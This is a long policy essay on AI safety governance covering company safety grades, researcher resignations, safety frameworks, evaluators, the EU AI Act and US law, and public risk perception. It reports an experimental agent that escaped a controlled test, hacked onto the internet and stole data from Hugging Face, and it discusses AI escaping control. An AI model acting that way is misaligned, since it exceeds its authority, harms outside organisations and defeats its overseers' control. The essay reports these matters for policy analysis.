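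Axios reports that existential safety was the industry's weakest area in July. The reviewers gave companies some credit for trying to understand what happens inside their models, monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer, and including loss of control in their plans. In the previous edition, in December 2025, no company got more than a D in this area, and Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Meta, xAI and Z.ai got an F, according to The Independent. That leaves a D for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Fortune (2025) that the reviewers found it "kind of jarring" that companies were pursuing superintelligence without a plan for managing it safely.

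After the December edition, Google DeepMind told Reuters it would keep improving safety and governance as its models advanced. OpenAI said it invested heavily in safety research and tested its models with independent experts. Neither company addressed the specific complaint about controlling AI more capable than its makers.

There are good reasons to doubt that the grades measure safety. The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence and chooses the reviewers. The grades also depend on what a company discloses, and all three Fs in July went to companies that hadn't answered the questionnaire. Mistral came last even though the European Union, where it is based, has some of the strictest AI laws. Its low grade may partly reflect how little it disclosed, although a company with a good plan has strong reason to publish it. eWeek considers the index more useful for judging how a company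 is run than for comparing products.

A high rank doesn't mean approval either. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that Anthropic led five of the six areas, but that the reviewers criticised its "questionable military engagements". OpenAI led the sixth area, risk assessment, so Anthropic must have come first in existential safety, where the whole industry did badly.

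### The warnings of autumn 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that AI could cause human extinction. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026), Coxon said neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to the risk rose sharply afterwards.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what their developers intend (alignment science), personally estimated the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. That is at least twice the median answer to AI Impacts' general question in 2023, and it covers a much shorter period. Hubinger also judged current models to be low-risk. The two views are compatible if the danger comes from models that companies have not yet built. In that case, the safety of today's models is poor evidence that anyone is ready for the next ones.

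By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left. Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026) reports that Robinson called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. Outsiders cannot easily check this reply, because they rarely learn when a company delays a product for safety reasons.

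On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, went further in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), whose title states his advice. Anthropic has long held nearly the opposite position. A spokesperson told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the company wants "a race to the top on safety", in which it builds AI carefully and succeeds commercially, giving rivals a reason to compete on safety. That strategy requires people who prioritize safety to work at the company.

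Many people outside Anthropic no longer believe in its strategy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded a body that sets safety benchmarks, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, more than 100 people, including Coxon, protested outside its San Francisco headquarters, calling for a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI without human involvement. Anthropic had itself warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its share prospectus, so both sides accept that the danger exists but disagree about whether the company is reducing it.

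A handful of resignations can't show what most staff think. Employees who stay may be satisfied with the company's precautions, may think they can do more good from inside, or may be waiting for their shares to rise. Those who leave can speak more freely, but journalists seldom interview people who quit because they find the safety rules excessive.

Departures also affect later surveys. Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 employees think its preparations are inadequate. If half of them take Bengio's advice and leave, 150 of the remaining 850 hold that view. The share falls from 30% to 18%, though nobody has changed their mind. A staff survey would then make the company look better prepared, even though it had lost many of the people most concerned with preparation.

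### What the companies offer as planning

The main public plans are safety frameworks, in which a company lists capabilities that would be dangerous, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and tests new models for them. The company promises particular safeguards once a model reaches a set level, and may promise to delay a release until they work. This is a sensible way to plan under uncertainty because nobody has to predict when the danger will arrive. But it depends on the tests keeping up with the models and on the company doing what it promised.

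Tests of AI models can suddenly stop being useful. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines part of a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace the company's entry-level researchers, and that the risk of it automating research of any kind was therefore very low. The model had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report to say that one of the 16 had never directly answered the question.

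Sixteen employees who use a model every day may know more about it than any standard test can show. But sixteen is a small group, and they work for the company whose risk they are assessing. A company that plans to slow down when a model becomes too capable needs a better way to tell when that has happened.

Companies can withdraw voluntary rules when their circumstances change. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all previously banned military uses of AI but turned towards them between 2024 and 2026.

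Outside evaluators are meant to reduce the need for trust. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its employees, and compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic can't veto the evaluators' reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

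These arrangements are a real improvement on a company assessing its own work, and they resemble the independent testing that Americans told Gallup they wanted. But outside evaluators have less authority behind them than bank examiners, who work for a regulator that can fine a bank or close it. Evaluators invited by a company can publish a critical report, which may embarrass the company into acting, but they cannot stop a release.

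On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would move over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Like their proposal, the Statement on Superintelligence makes further development depend on evidence of safety.

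A limit needs a measure, and they suggested perplexity, an idea of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text. As the model reads, it assigns a probability to every word that could come next. If p is the probability it gave to the word that did come next, and N is the number of words, then

perplexity = exp(−(sum of ln p) / N)

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to two words in a text. The natural logarithms are −0.69 and −2.08, which average −1.39, so the model's perplexity is exp(1.39), or 4. Its average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would set a minimum, and companies could not go below it without showing that their safeguards were adequate.

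Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that a limit based on perplexity would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. This last objection is the most serious, because such training can make a model much better at carrying out a plan or breaking into a computer without making it better at predicting text. A company could therefore obey the limit while its models became more dangerous.

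Neither side objects to the principle of pacing. The leaders of OpenAI and a senior figure at Anthropic are now discussing how to measure the point at which companies should have to stop and show their safeguards. This implies that they don't think existing frameworks are enough for what comes later.

### The case for preparing step by step

Some specialists think this approach rests on a mistaken view of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. Laboratories develop new abilities quickly, but hospitals, banks and armies adopt them slowly because they have to reorganise their work, satisfy regulators and learn where the system fails, which gives people time to correct mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour resilience, meaning defences that help against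 many kinds of harm, and warn that drastic efforts to restrict the technology could concentrate power in a few hands.

On this view, institutions need to be ready for the next model and able to learn from it, but they need not be ready for superintelligence today. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the American government asked OpenAI to limit the first preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners so that its abilities could be assessed, and that the public release followed on 9 July 2026. The government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their hacking abilities. Officials found a possible danger, delayed wider access and then allowed it, much as a step-by-step approach would require.

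The researchers who opposed regulating AI with subjective experience for now, but not permanently, seem to have reasoned similarly. A rule written for a system that nobody has built may ban the wrong thing. Early rules would also rest on thought experiments, which give regulators weaker evidence than experience with real models.

The argument depends on slow adoption, which is less certain in AI research. A hospital may take ten years to change how it works, but by August Anthropic's agents were already working six times as many hours as its staff. If AI speeds up AI development, the most important changes could happen inside a few companies that adopt new models immediately.

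It also depends on how quickly institutions react. Suppose a government needs 18 months to turn a worrying test result into an enforced rule, and AI can complete three-hour tasks at the start. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 12 months, it will reach about eight and a half hours by the time the rule applies. If it doubles every four months, it will reach about 68 hours, and the rule will regulate a kind of AI that companies have long since surpassed. Asking a company to delay a release takes far less time than passing a law, so the early access that evaluators and governments now have is very valuable to the step-by-step case.

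## Whether law should follow the product's use or the system's general ability

The American government asked OpenAI to limit the preview of GPT-5.6 because of what the model could do, before the public had used it. New York's law on chatbots for minors instead restricts what companies may offer children, however capable the underlying model is. Specialists disagree about which kind of rule governments should rely on. One group holds the same combination of views on narrow and general AI that the public is said to hold.

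### The case for regulating uses

*Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, given to a US Senate forum in late 2023, compares AI to the electric motor. Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the research team Google Brain, calls the motor a technology and a blender or an electric car an application. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either could drive a dangerous medical device or the machinery in a bioweapons lab. Governments therefore regulate medical devices and weapons rather than motors. Ng thinks they should likewise regulate the applications of AI rather than the models, and that judging a model by the computation used to train it is like judging a motor by its horsepower.

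Ng still wants a good deal of regulation. He wants stricter rules for applications with more users, since a chatbot with 100 million users can do more harm than a research project with 100. He also wants the largest platforms to disclose more. One of his examples was AI that simulates a boyfriend or girlfriend and manipulates people for profit, a practice the public might otherwise learn about only by luck.

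Yann LeCun, until recently Meta's chief AI scientist, has held a similar position for years. In The Star's *Facebook AI guru says regulate its use, not the tech* (2021), he favoured "regulating a particular application rather than a technology". He told a British parliamentary group in January 2026, "Do not regulate research and development", and warned that such rules help big technology companies capture the regulators. But according to CFA Institute's *AI Strategy After the LLM Boom* (2026), he wanted rules wherever companies deploy AI in ways that could greatly affect people's rights.

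Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest argument in *AI as Normal Technology*. They point out that whether an ability is harmful depends on context, which a model often lacks. A model that drafts a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is advertising shoes or stealing passwords, so the developer can't make it refuse the thief without also taking a useful tool from honest users. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training work against the thief whether or not the model refuses. Narayanan and Kapoor would similarly defend against biological weapons at the points where an attacker has to obtain materials and equipment.

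They extended the argument in May 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens companies instead of the people who misuse their products, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They don't rule out such measures but want a stronger justification for them. Their cautionary example is encryption. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

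Self-driving cars are good evidence for basing law on a product's use. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that Cruise fell behind its rival Waymo largely because its worse safety record led to the loss of its licence. Regulators didn't need to know how capable its software was in general. But Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that regulators have been slow to act on social media, where harm is much harder to trace to a product. Companion chatbots are probably more like social media, because a family may discover months of conversations only after a death, whereas a crash leaves a damaged car and a police report.

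Regulating by use has a bigger problem with harm that happens before there is a product. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an experimental agent had broken out of a controlled test. According to Max Tegmark in Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, the agent spent four and a half days trying to complete a task, then hacked its way onto the internet and into four other organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face, where it stole data. OpenAI had not released the agent, and no customer was involved. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably reply that better security at Hugging Face might have stopped it. But the incident makes LeCun's advice to leave research alone much harder to defend.

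Ng's case also depends on extinction being extremely unlikely. In the Senate statement, Ng multiplied three guesses about the next 100 years: a 0.1% chance that a leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity, a 1% chance that other leading systems fail to raise the alarm or stop it, and a 1% chance that the first system gets the means to do it.

0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 10,000,000

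Ng offered this only to illustrate the method. The method is useful, but the answer depends entirely on the guesses, and raising each of them tenfold gives 1 in 10,000. Each later guess also has to assume that the earlier steps have happened. If one company's training methods produced a system with a dangerous goal, rival systems trained in similar ways might have the same fault. A 1% chance that those systems fail to help would then be far too low. Narayanan and Kapoor don't trust such figures from either side. Their *At a glance* lists a 2024 essay arguing that estimates of existential risk are too unreliable to guide policy.

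### The case for keeping tools and stopping superintelligence

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, objects to systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) describes this combination as artificial general intelligence. A system with one or two of these properties can still be a tool. The Go-playing program AlphaGo was highly capable but narrow, and a small language model is general but neither very capable nor autonomous. A system with all three at or above the level of top humans could replace people, and Aguirre doubts that anyone could control it.

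Tegmark uses the same scheme. In Web Summit's *The 95% AI*, he classes self-driving cars as controllable tools because, although they act on their own, they only drive. In his statement to the U.S. Senate, he also accepts general-purpose systems that people can control, even if they surpass the brightest humans in some fields. Like-minded commentators are often enthusiastic about AI products. The host of The Cognitive Revolution's podcast *Superintelligence* signed the Statement on Superintelligence and is also "more passionate than ever about AI doctors".

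The claim that people accept narrow products and fear general systems describes these commentators fairly well, though it did not fit the British survey. The commentators' position is consistent, since a person can welcome a robotaxi and oppose superintelligence, just as a person can own a chainsaw and object to a neighbour's pet tiger. Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future* also makes this comparison.

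Aguirre's proposals follow from this distinction:

- Companies would have to measure and report the computation they use to train and run AI.
- Governments would cap that computation, partly through security features built into the chips.
- Developers of systems that combine all three properties would face strict liability, meaning that they would pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Makers of more limited systems would get legal protection from it.
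- The most capable systems would need guarantees of safety before anyone developed them, while specialised products would face lighter rules.

A cap on computation is attractive because computation is far easier to measure than ability, and only a handful of companies make the specialised hardware. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and that training keeps getting cheaper, so enforcement would have to become steadily harsher. Aguirre anticipates part of this objection in the appendices of *Keep the Future Human*, where an international agency could lower the limit as algorithms improved. But lowering it would bring more and more ordinary companies under the agency's control, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor fear.

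The boundary around tools may also be less secure than it looks, because a company can take a model that only answers questions and connect it to software that lets it browse, run programs and set itself further tasks. This adds autonomy without new training, so a limit on training computation wouldn't prevent it. Aguirre also proposes limiting how fast models run and requiring a stated probability of failure for autonomous systems, with a justification. Asked whether society can manage even the permitted tools, he answers "a clear...maybe", because they could still impersonate people, displace workers and use manipulation to hold attention.

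Tegmark says that if a health inspector finds rats in a sandwich shop, the owner can't sell sandwiches but could legally release an AI girlfriend for 11-year-olds instead. This was an exaggeration by July 2026, when California and New York already had laws on companion chatbots. Tegmark proposes requiring companies to meet safety standards before releasing a product, as drug makers do, and banning anyone from letting AI improve itself without human involvement. Only the ban would apply to work inside a laboratory.

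Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Senator Sanders announced a bill in September to permanently ban superintelligent AI. This is stricter than the ban proposed in the Statement on Superintelligence, which would end once scientists and the public were satisfied.

### The case for dealing first with present harms

In March 2023, the AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell and the linguists Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major responded to the open letter that called for a six-month pause. They wrote that the harms of AI are "real and present and follow from the acts of people and corporations", and cited exploited workers, data taken without consent, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted companies to document their training data, label generated content and answer for what their products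 do. They argued that talk of powerful digital minds makes the technology seem responsible and draws attention away from its owners.

Gebru had helped produce some of the best-known evidence of such harm. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that classified faces by sex. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. In 2020, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. A regulator who waited for systems with high general ability would have ignored this software, which performed a single task.

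AI Now Institute's *Fight Federal Preemption to Preserve Local and State Authority over AI Regulation* makes the related argument that companies use AI to "expand the power of bosses, landlords, and corporations" over workers and tenants. If a program rejects a tenant's application, she needs a right to an explanation and an appeal, which a cap on computation would not provide.

It is hard to dispute that present harms deserve attention, but the claim that warnings of extinction reduce that attention is an empirical one. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested it in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online experiments, publishing their plans before collecting the data, with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read news headlines that presented AI as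 a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits, and then asked them about a range of risks.

Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. People were much more worried about the immediate harms whichever headlines they read. This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the claim, because random assignment means the result can't be due to different sorts of people choosing different news.

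The experiments are weaker evidence about the effect of years of coverage, since participants read a few headlines and answered straight away. They may also have missed a small effect. If each experiment had 3,600 people split evenly between the three kinds of headline, the margin of error on the difference between two groups would be about four percentage points for a yes-or-no question.

Hoes and Gilardi studied the public, while the critics are often talking about legislators, funders and journalists. Ng, who disagrees with Gebru and Bender about much else, makes the same complaint about Congress and the White House. Even if its members worry about both extinction and tenant screening, a committee that spends its only hearing of the month on extinction has none left for tenant screening. In autumn 2025, California's Governor Newsom signed a law on the most capable models and another on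 companion chatbots two weeks apart, which suggests that legislatures have some room for both, though it doesn't show how many other bills were crowded out.

### The case for doing both, and the European example

Jeremie Harris, who advises governments on AI security, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that some risks "irreducibly, come from the model". Harris argued in the testimony, published by openparliament.ca, that nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model, so regulating them one by one will not work. A Lawfare article compares AI with aviation, where the authorities approve a new aircraft before it flies and also license pilots, supervise maintenance and decide where planes can land. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a working paper from the legal research group LawAI, identifies seven stages where the law can act, including those involving model developers, companies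 that deploy applications, and end users.

The aviation comparison helps to answer an objection in the title of an essay by the Berkeley computer scientist Stoica (2026), *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*. Governments inspect aircraft before they carry passengers, and this precaution is less restrictive than imprisonment.

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the most developed attempt to do both. Most of it sorts AI by use. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring and most live facial recognition by police in public places. It also lists high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring and decisions about welfare benefits. Companies that supply AI for these uses must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep records and make human oversight possible. Some other uses carry only transparency duties, and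 most remaining AI has no special duties. These categories don't closely match public opinion. Police use of facial recognition, which the Act restricts most severely, was among the most popular uses in the British survey.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to labelling whole fields as high-risk. In insurance, for example, software that reads scanned forms is much less dangerous than software that decides claims. The EU AI Act partly addresses this objection by exempting some systems on its high-risk list if they perform only a narrow procedural task.

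A separate chapter covers general-purpose models. Their developers must write technical documentation, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Models with "systemic risk" carry further duties. The Act presumes such risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. For a typical language model, a good approximation is

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

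where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, had 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵, nearly four times the threshold.

Ng's complaint about horsepower applies here, since a smaller model can be more dangerous than a larger one. But the threshold determines only which models developers must examine closely, and the Commission can add others. Ng also relies on a proxy when he proposes stricter rules for products with more users.

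In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act's timetable. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026) covers the newest ban, on apps that create fake nude images of people.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First bans |
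| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine model developers; duty to tell people they are talking to AI |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on nudification apps |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (originally August 2027) |

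The duties for models began 28 months before those for high-risk uses. The Commission justified delaying the high-risk duties mainly by saying that the technical standards companies needed were not ready, and businesses had lobbied for more time. Fear of extinction doesn't seem to have caused this order, though people who want present harms dealt with first have reason to be annoyed by it.

#### Three products under the Act

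The Act mostly does not cover self-driving cars. European vehicle law governs their approval, and the Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply to them only indirectly, when the Commission writes new vehicle rules. Self-driving cars, the product that worried the British public most, have their own regulator because vehicle engineers already know how to test cars.

By default, the Act puts companion chatbots in the class with transparency duties, so their makers must ensure that users know they are talking to AI. The Act also bans systems that cause significant harm by manipulating people or by exploiting the vulnerability of children. The ban could cover the worst cases, but a regulator would have to prove the harm and its link to the chatbot's design. Friendship and emotional support are not on the high-risk list, so the Act's default rules are looser than the new laws in California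 and New York, and much looser than most American parents would like.

A frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, brings the heaviest duties of the three if it passes the threshold. Its developer must test it, reduce systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice that helps developers comply includes loss of control among the risks to assess. A developer that breaches its legal duties can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

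The main advantage of regulating both the model and the product is that if one company trained the model and another built the companion chatbot on it, both would have duties. But even the model rules have a gap around research. The EU AI Act exempts testing and development before a model goes on the market, and it counts an incident as serious only if it leads to something like a death, major damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* therefore urges regulators to interpret the reporting duty according to its purpose, so that events like the break-in at Hugging Face are reported.

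### The American arrangement

The United States also regulates both uses and models, but without a single overall design. In some fields, federal agencies apply product rules. For example, the Food and Drug Administration reviews medical devices that contain AI much as it reviews other devices. Vehicle rules and state laws on companion chatbots also apply to particular products.

States have also written the only binding rules specifically for frontier models. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Llama 3.1 would fall well below it. The largest developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and all covered developers must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Transparency International U.S. (2025) values the law most for protecting employees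 who warn of catastrophic risks, even when the company has broken no law. This protection matters because the most dangerous practices may still be legal. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has similar aims and requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

Newsom had vetoed a stricter California bill in 2024, objecting that it targeted the largest models without considering whether anyone used them in high-risk settings. SB 53 also singles out models by size, but mostly requires disclosure. Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism applies to laws like the vetoed bill but not to laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

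The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a December 2025 executive order gave agencies several tasks to complete by 11 March, and only the Justice Department met the deadline, by setting up a task force to challenge the state laws in court. The White House later proposed that Congress bar states from limiting AI development but let them keep general consumer protection laws. Ng, in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026), supports this proposal, which fits his distinction between technology and applications. The AI Now Institute and Transparency International U.S. oppose overriding the states, partly because Congress has passed no comparable protections.

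For frontier models, the main federal measure is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors who will check compliance with them.

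The accord is voluntary, so a company that misses a deadline risks embarrassment but no fine under it. However, it could cover more than the European rules in one respect, because an auditor of a company's internal controls may examine experiments on unreleased systems, such as the agent that attacked Hugging Face.

### Where the four positions part

There is little disagreement about products such as cars and medical devices. Ng wants them to be safe, Aguirre wants proportionate oversight of them, and Gebru and Bender want their makers to be accountable. Openness also has wide support. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini and three forecasters who expect superintelligence, probably within a decade. All six supported independent audits, stronger protection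 for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They also agreed that nobody should give today's AI autonomous control of critical systems.

The main dispute is about licences, caps and bans, and it depends largely on whether people can let AI become very capable without letting it become powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor think they can, by limiting what AI systems are allowed to do, monitoring them and strengthening whatever the systems might attack. Aguirre thinks these limits will fail against a system more capable than the people who set them.

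Both sides also fear the concentration of power, but they disagree about whether powerful models should be widely available. Narayanan and Kapoor would make them so, to keep a few companies from controlling them. Aguirre would restrict their release, because users can remove the safeguards, and would spread the benefits through public ownership and other means.

Some of this evidence is already available. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in the joint essay that their view will have failed if, within the next decade, companies develop and deploy AI that matches top humans at virtually everything. They also expect, in predictions that researchers can test sooner, that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If it did, the case for relying on human oversight would be much weaker. The AI Futures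 Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* already disputes their claim that advanced AI will spread slowly.

All six contributors to the joint essay expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That forecast has already failed in mathematics. But mathematics is a favourable case for AI, because a system can check its own proofs without waiting for a clinical trial or a factory. Equally fast progress in medicine or engineering would be stronger evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

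Aguirre and Tegmark would accept more capable systems given a credible, preferably mathematical, guarantee that people could shut them down. Years of safe operation would probably not be enough, since a system might behave well until it was able to escape. Evidence about enforcement could change their choice of policy more quickly. Even if the danger were real, a cap on computation would lose most of its value if developers learned to match the best models with a hundredth as much.

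Gebru, Bender and others who put present harms first argue that warnings about extinction distract from those harms. Useful evidence on this would come from legislatures and regulators, where researchers could count hearings, staff and enforcement cases before and after a wave of such warnings. If work on discrimination and labour continued at the same rate, the claim would be weaker there too. A serious attack carried out by an autonomous system would also blur the distinction between present harms and future risks, because loss of control would then be a present harm.

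People who want to regulate both uses and models have to show that the extra layer of rules is worth the burden. The European rules will test this once the high-risk duties apply. The case for keeping the model duties will be strong if they uncover dangers that no product regulator would have found. But if they mostly produce documents that nobody uses, while companies wait years for the product standards, Ng's objection to regulating motors will look stronger.

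## Why people judge the products differently

Andrew Ng would regulate AI by what a product is for, while Anthony Aguirre would regulate it by how general, capable and autonomous a system is. Public concern doesn't seem to follow either rule. In the British survey of eight AI uses, people were far more concerned about driverless cars than about police facial recognition, although both are narrow products. Concern about large language models, which are general, fell in between. Researchers have suggested several reasons for such differences, and comparing self-driving cars, chatbots and superintelligence is a good way to test them.

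| | Self-driving cars | Chatbots | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct experience | About one American in 20 has ridden in one | About half of Americans use one | None, since it doesn't exist |
| Visible benefit | Easier travel for people who can't drive; fewer crashes, though few people believe it | Quick answers and help with writing | None yet, only promises such as new cures |
| Worst imagined harm | A fatal crash | A suicide after months of conversation | Human extinction |
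| Who bears the risk | Passengers and everyone else on the road | Mainly users, especially children and people in distress | Everyone |
| Regulator | Yes: vehicle safety agencies and, in the US, the states | Partly: new state laws and consumer protection law | None specifically; a few laws on frontier models come closest |
| Main poll result | 51% of Americans opposed driverless taxis in their area in May 2026 | In March 2026, 39% of American voters called chatbots good for the country and 39% called them bad | 58% of American voters opposed companies building it in September 2026 |

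The figures in the last row come from three different questions, so they rank the products only roughly. Opposition to driverless taxis was still only seven points lower than opposition to superintelligence, even though the possible harm from superintelligence is everyone's death rather than a pedestrian's.

Some researchers study why certain people worry more than others, but that is a separate question from why people judge the products differently. Ruth, the retired nurse, might be warier of all three products than her grandson because she is older, but her age couldn't explain why they both fear the car more than the chatbot.

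In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) sorted 5,255 American adults from a Pew survey into four groups by their answers to nine questions about AI. The most alarmed group made up 29% of the public. The more concerned a group was about AI, the more serious its members considered speeding, drunk driving and similar hazards in their own communities. Speeding has nothing to do with AI, so some people are probably more worried about danger in general, or more inclined to choose the strongest answer. But the pattern did not hold when respondents compared AI drivers with human ones. Those answers depended more on how much people trusted AI than on how prone they were to worry.

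### Dread and unfamiliarity

The best-known theory of why some hazards frighten people more than others comes from the psychologist Paul Slovic. In the 1970s Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and their colleagues asked people how risky they found 30 activities and technologies, and how strictly they wanted each regulated. According to *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?*, respondents also rated each hazard on nine characteristics, including whether people take the risk voluntarily, how much control they have over it, how new it is, and whether it kills people one at a time or many at once.

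Many of the nine ratings rose and fell together, so the researchers could reduce them to a few underlying dimensions. Slovic built *Perception of risk* (1987) around two of them:

- **Dread** is high when people feel they have no control over a hazard, when it could kill many people at once, and when those who bear the risk are not those who benefit.
- **Unfamiliarity**, which Slovic called "unknown risk", is high when a hazard is new, hard to observe, slow to show its effects and poorly understood by scientists.

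Nuclear power scored high on both dread and unfamiliarity, and bicycles scored low on both. Microwave ovens were unfamiliar but not much dreaded. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted it regulated, and unfamiliarity mattered less. Experts' judgements of risk followed expected deaths much more closely than the public's did.

The polls give a rough idea of where the three AI products belong on these two dimensions, though placing them properly would require ratings of each characteristic. Superintelligence is at the far end of both, because nobody has observed it, specialists disagree about it, and the feared outcome is uncontrollable and as large as possible. The theory predicts strong demand for strict rules, which pollsters have found.

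People see the risks of chatbots more like those of microwave ovens. The effects on users are new and slow to appear, but most people feel in control of a conversation, and the harm comes to one person at a time. People dread companion chatbots for children more, because parents have read about children's deaths.

Self-driving cars fall somewhere between chatbots and superintelligence. The software is unfamiliar and passengers have no control over it, but everyone knows what a car crash is, and a crash rarely kills more than a few people. So the theory correctly predicts more concern about cars than about chatbots. But it also predicts a much bigger gap between cars and superintelligence than the seven points in the table.

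Slovic's idea of an accident as a signal may explain part of this. A train wreck that kills many people can cause little alarm because people think they understand trains, while a small accident in an unfamiliar system can make them expect worse ones. American drivers became more afraid of self-driving cars around the time an Uber test car killed one pedestrian, but human drivers kill thousands of pedestrians a year without a similar rise in fear.

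Two newer studies support parts of the theory. In *Why do people resist AI-based autonomous cars?*, Park, Kim and Moon (2025) applied Slovic's approach to a July 2019 survey of 2,000 South Koreans. They found that perceived risk, knowledge and people's general image of the technology all influenced acceptance of self-driving vehicles. In the seven-country experiment on AI rules, Lundgren and Tallberg found that people preferred safety over innovation more strongly if they considered AI's consequences unpredictable or expected AI to affect them personally. Both studies compare people, though, so they don't show why one product alarms the public more than another.

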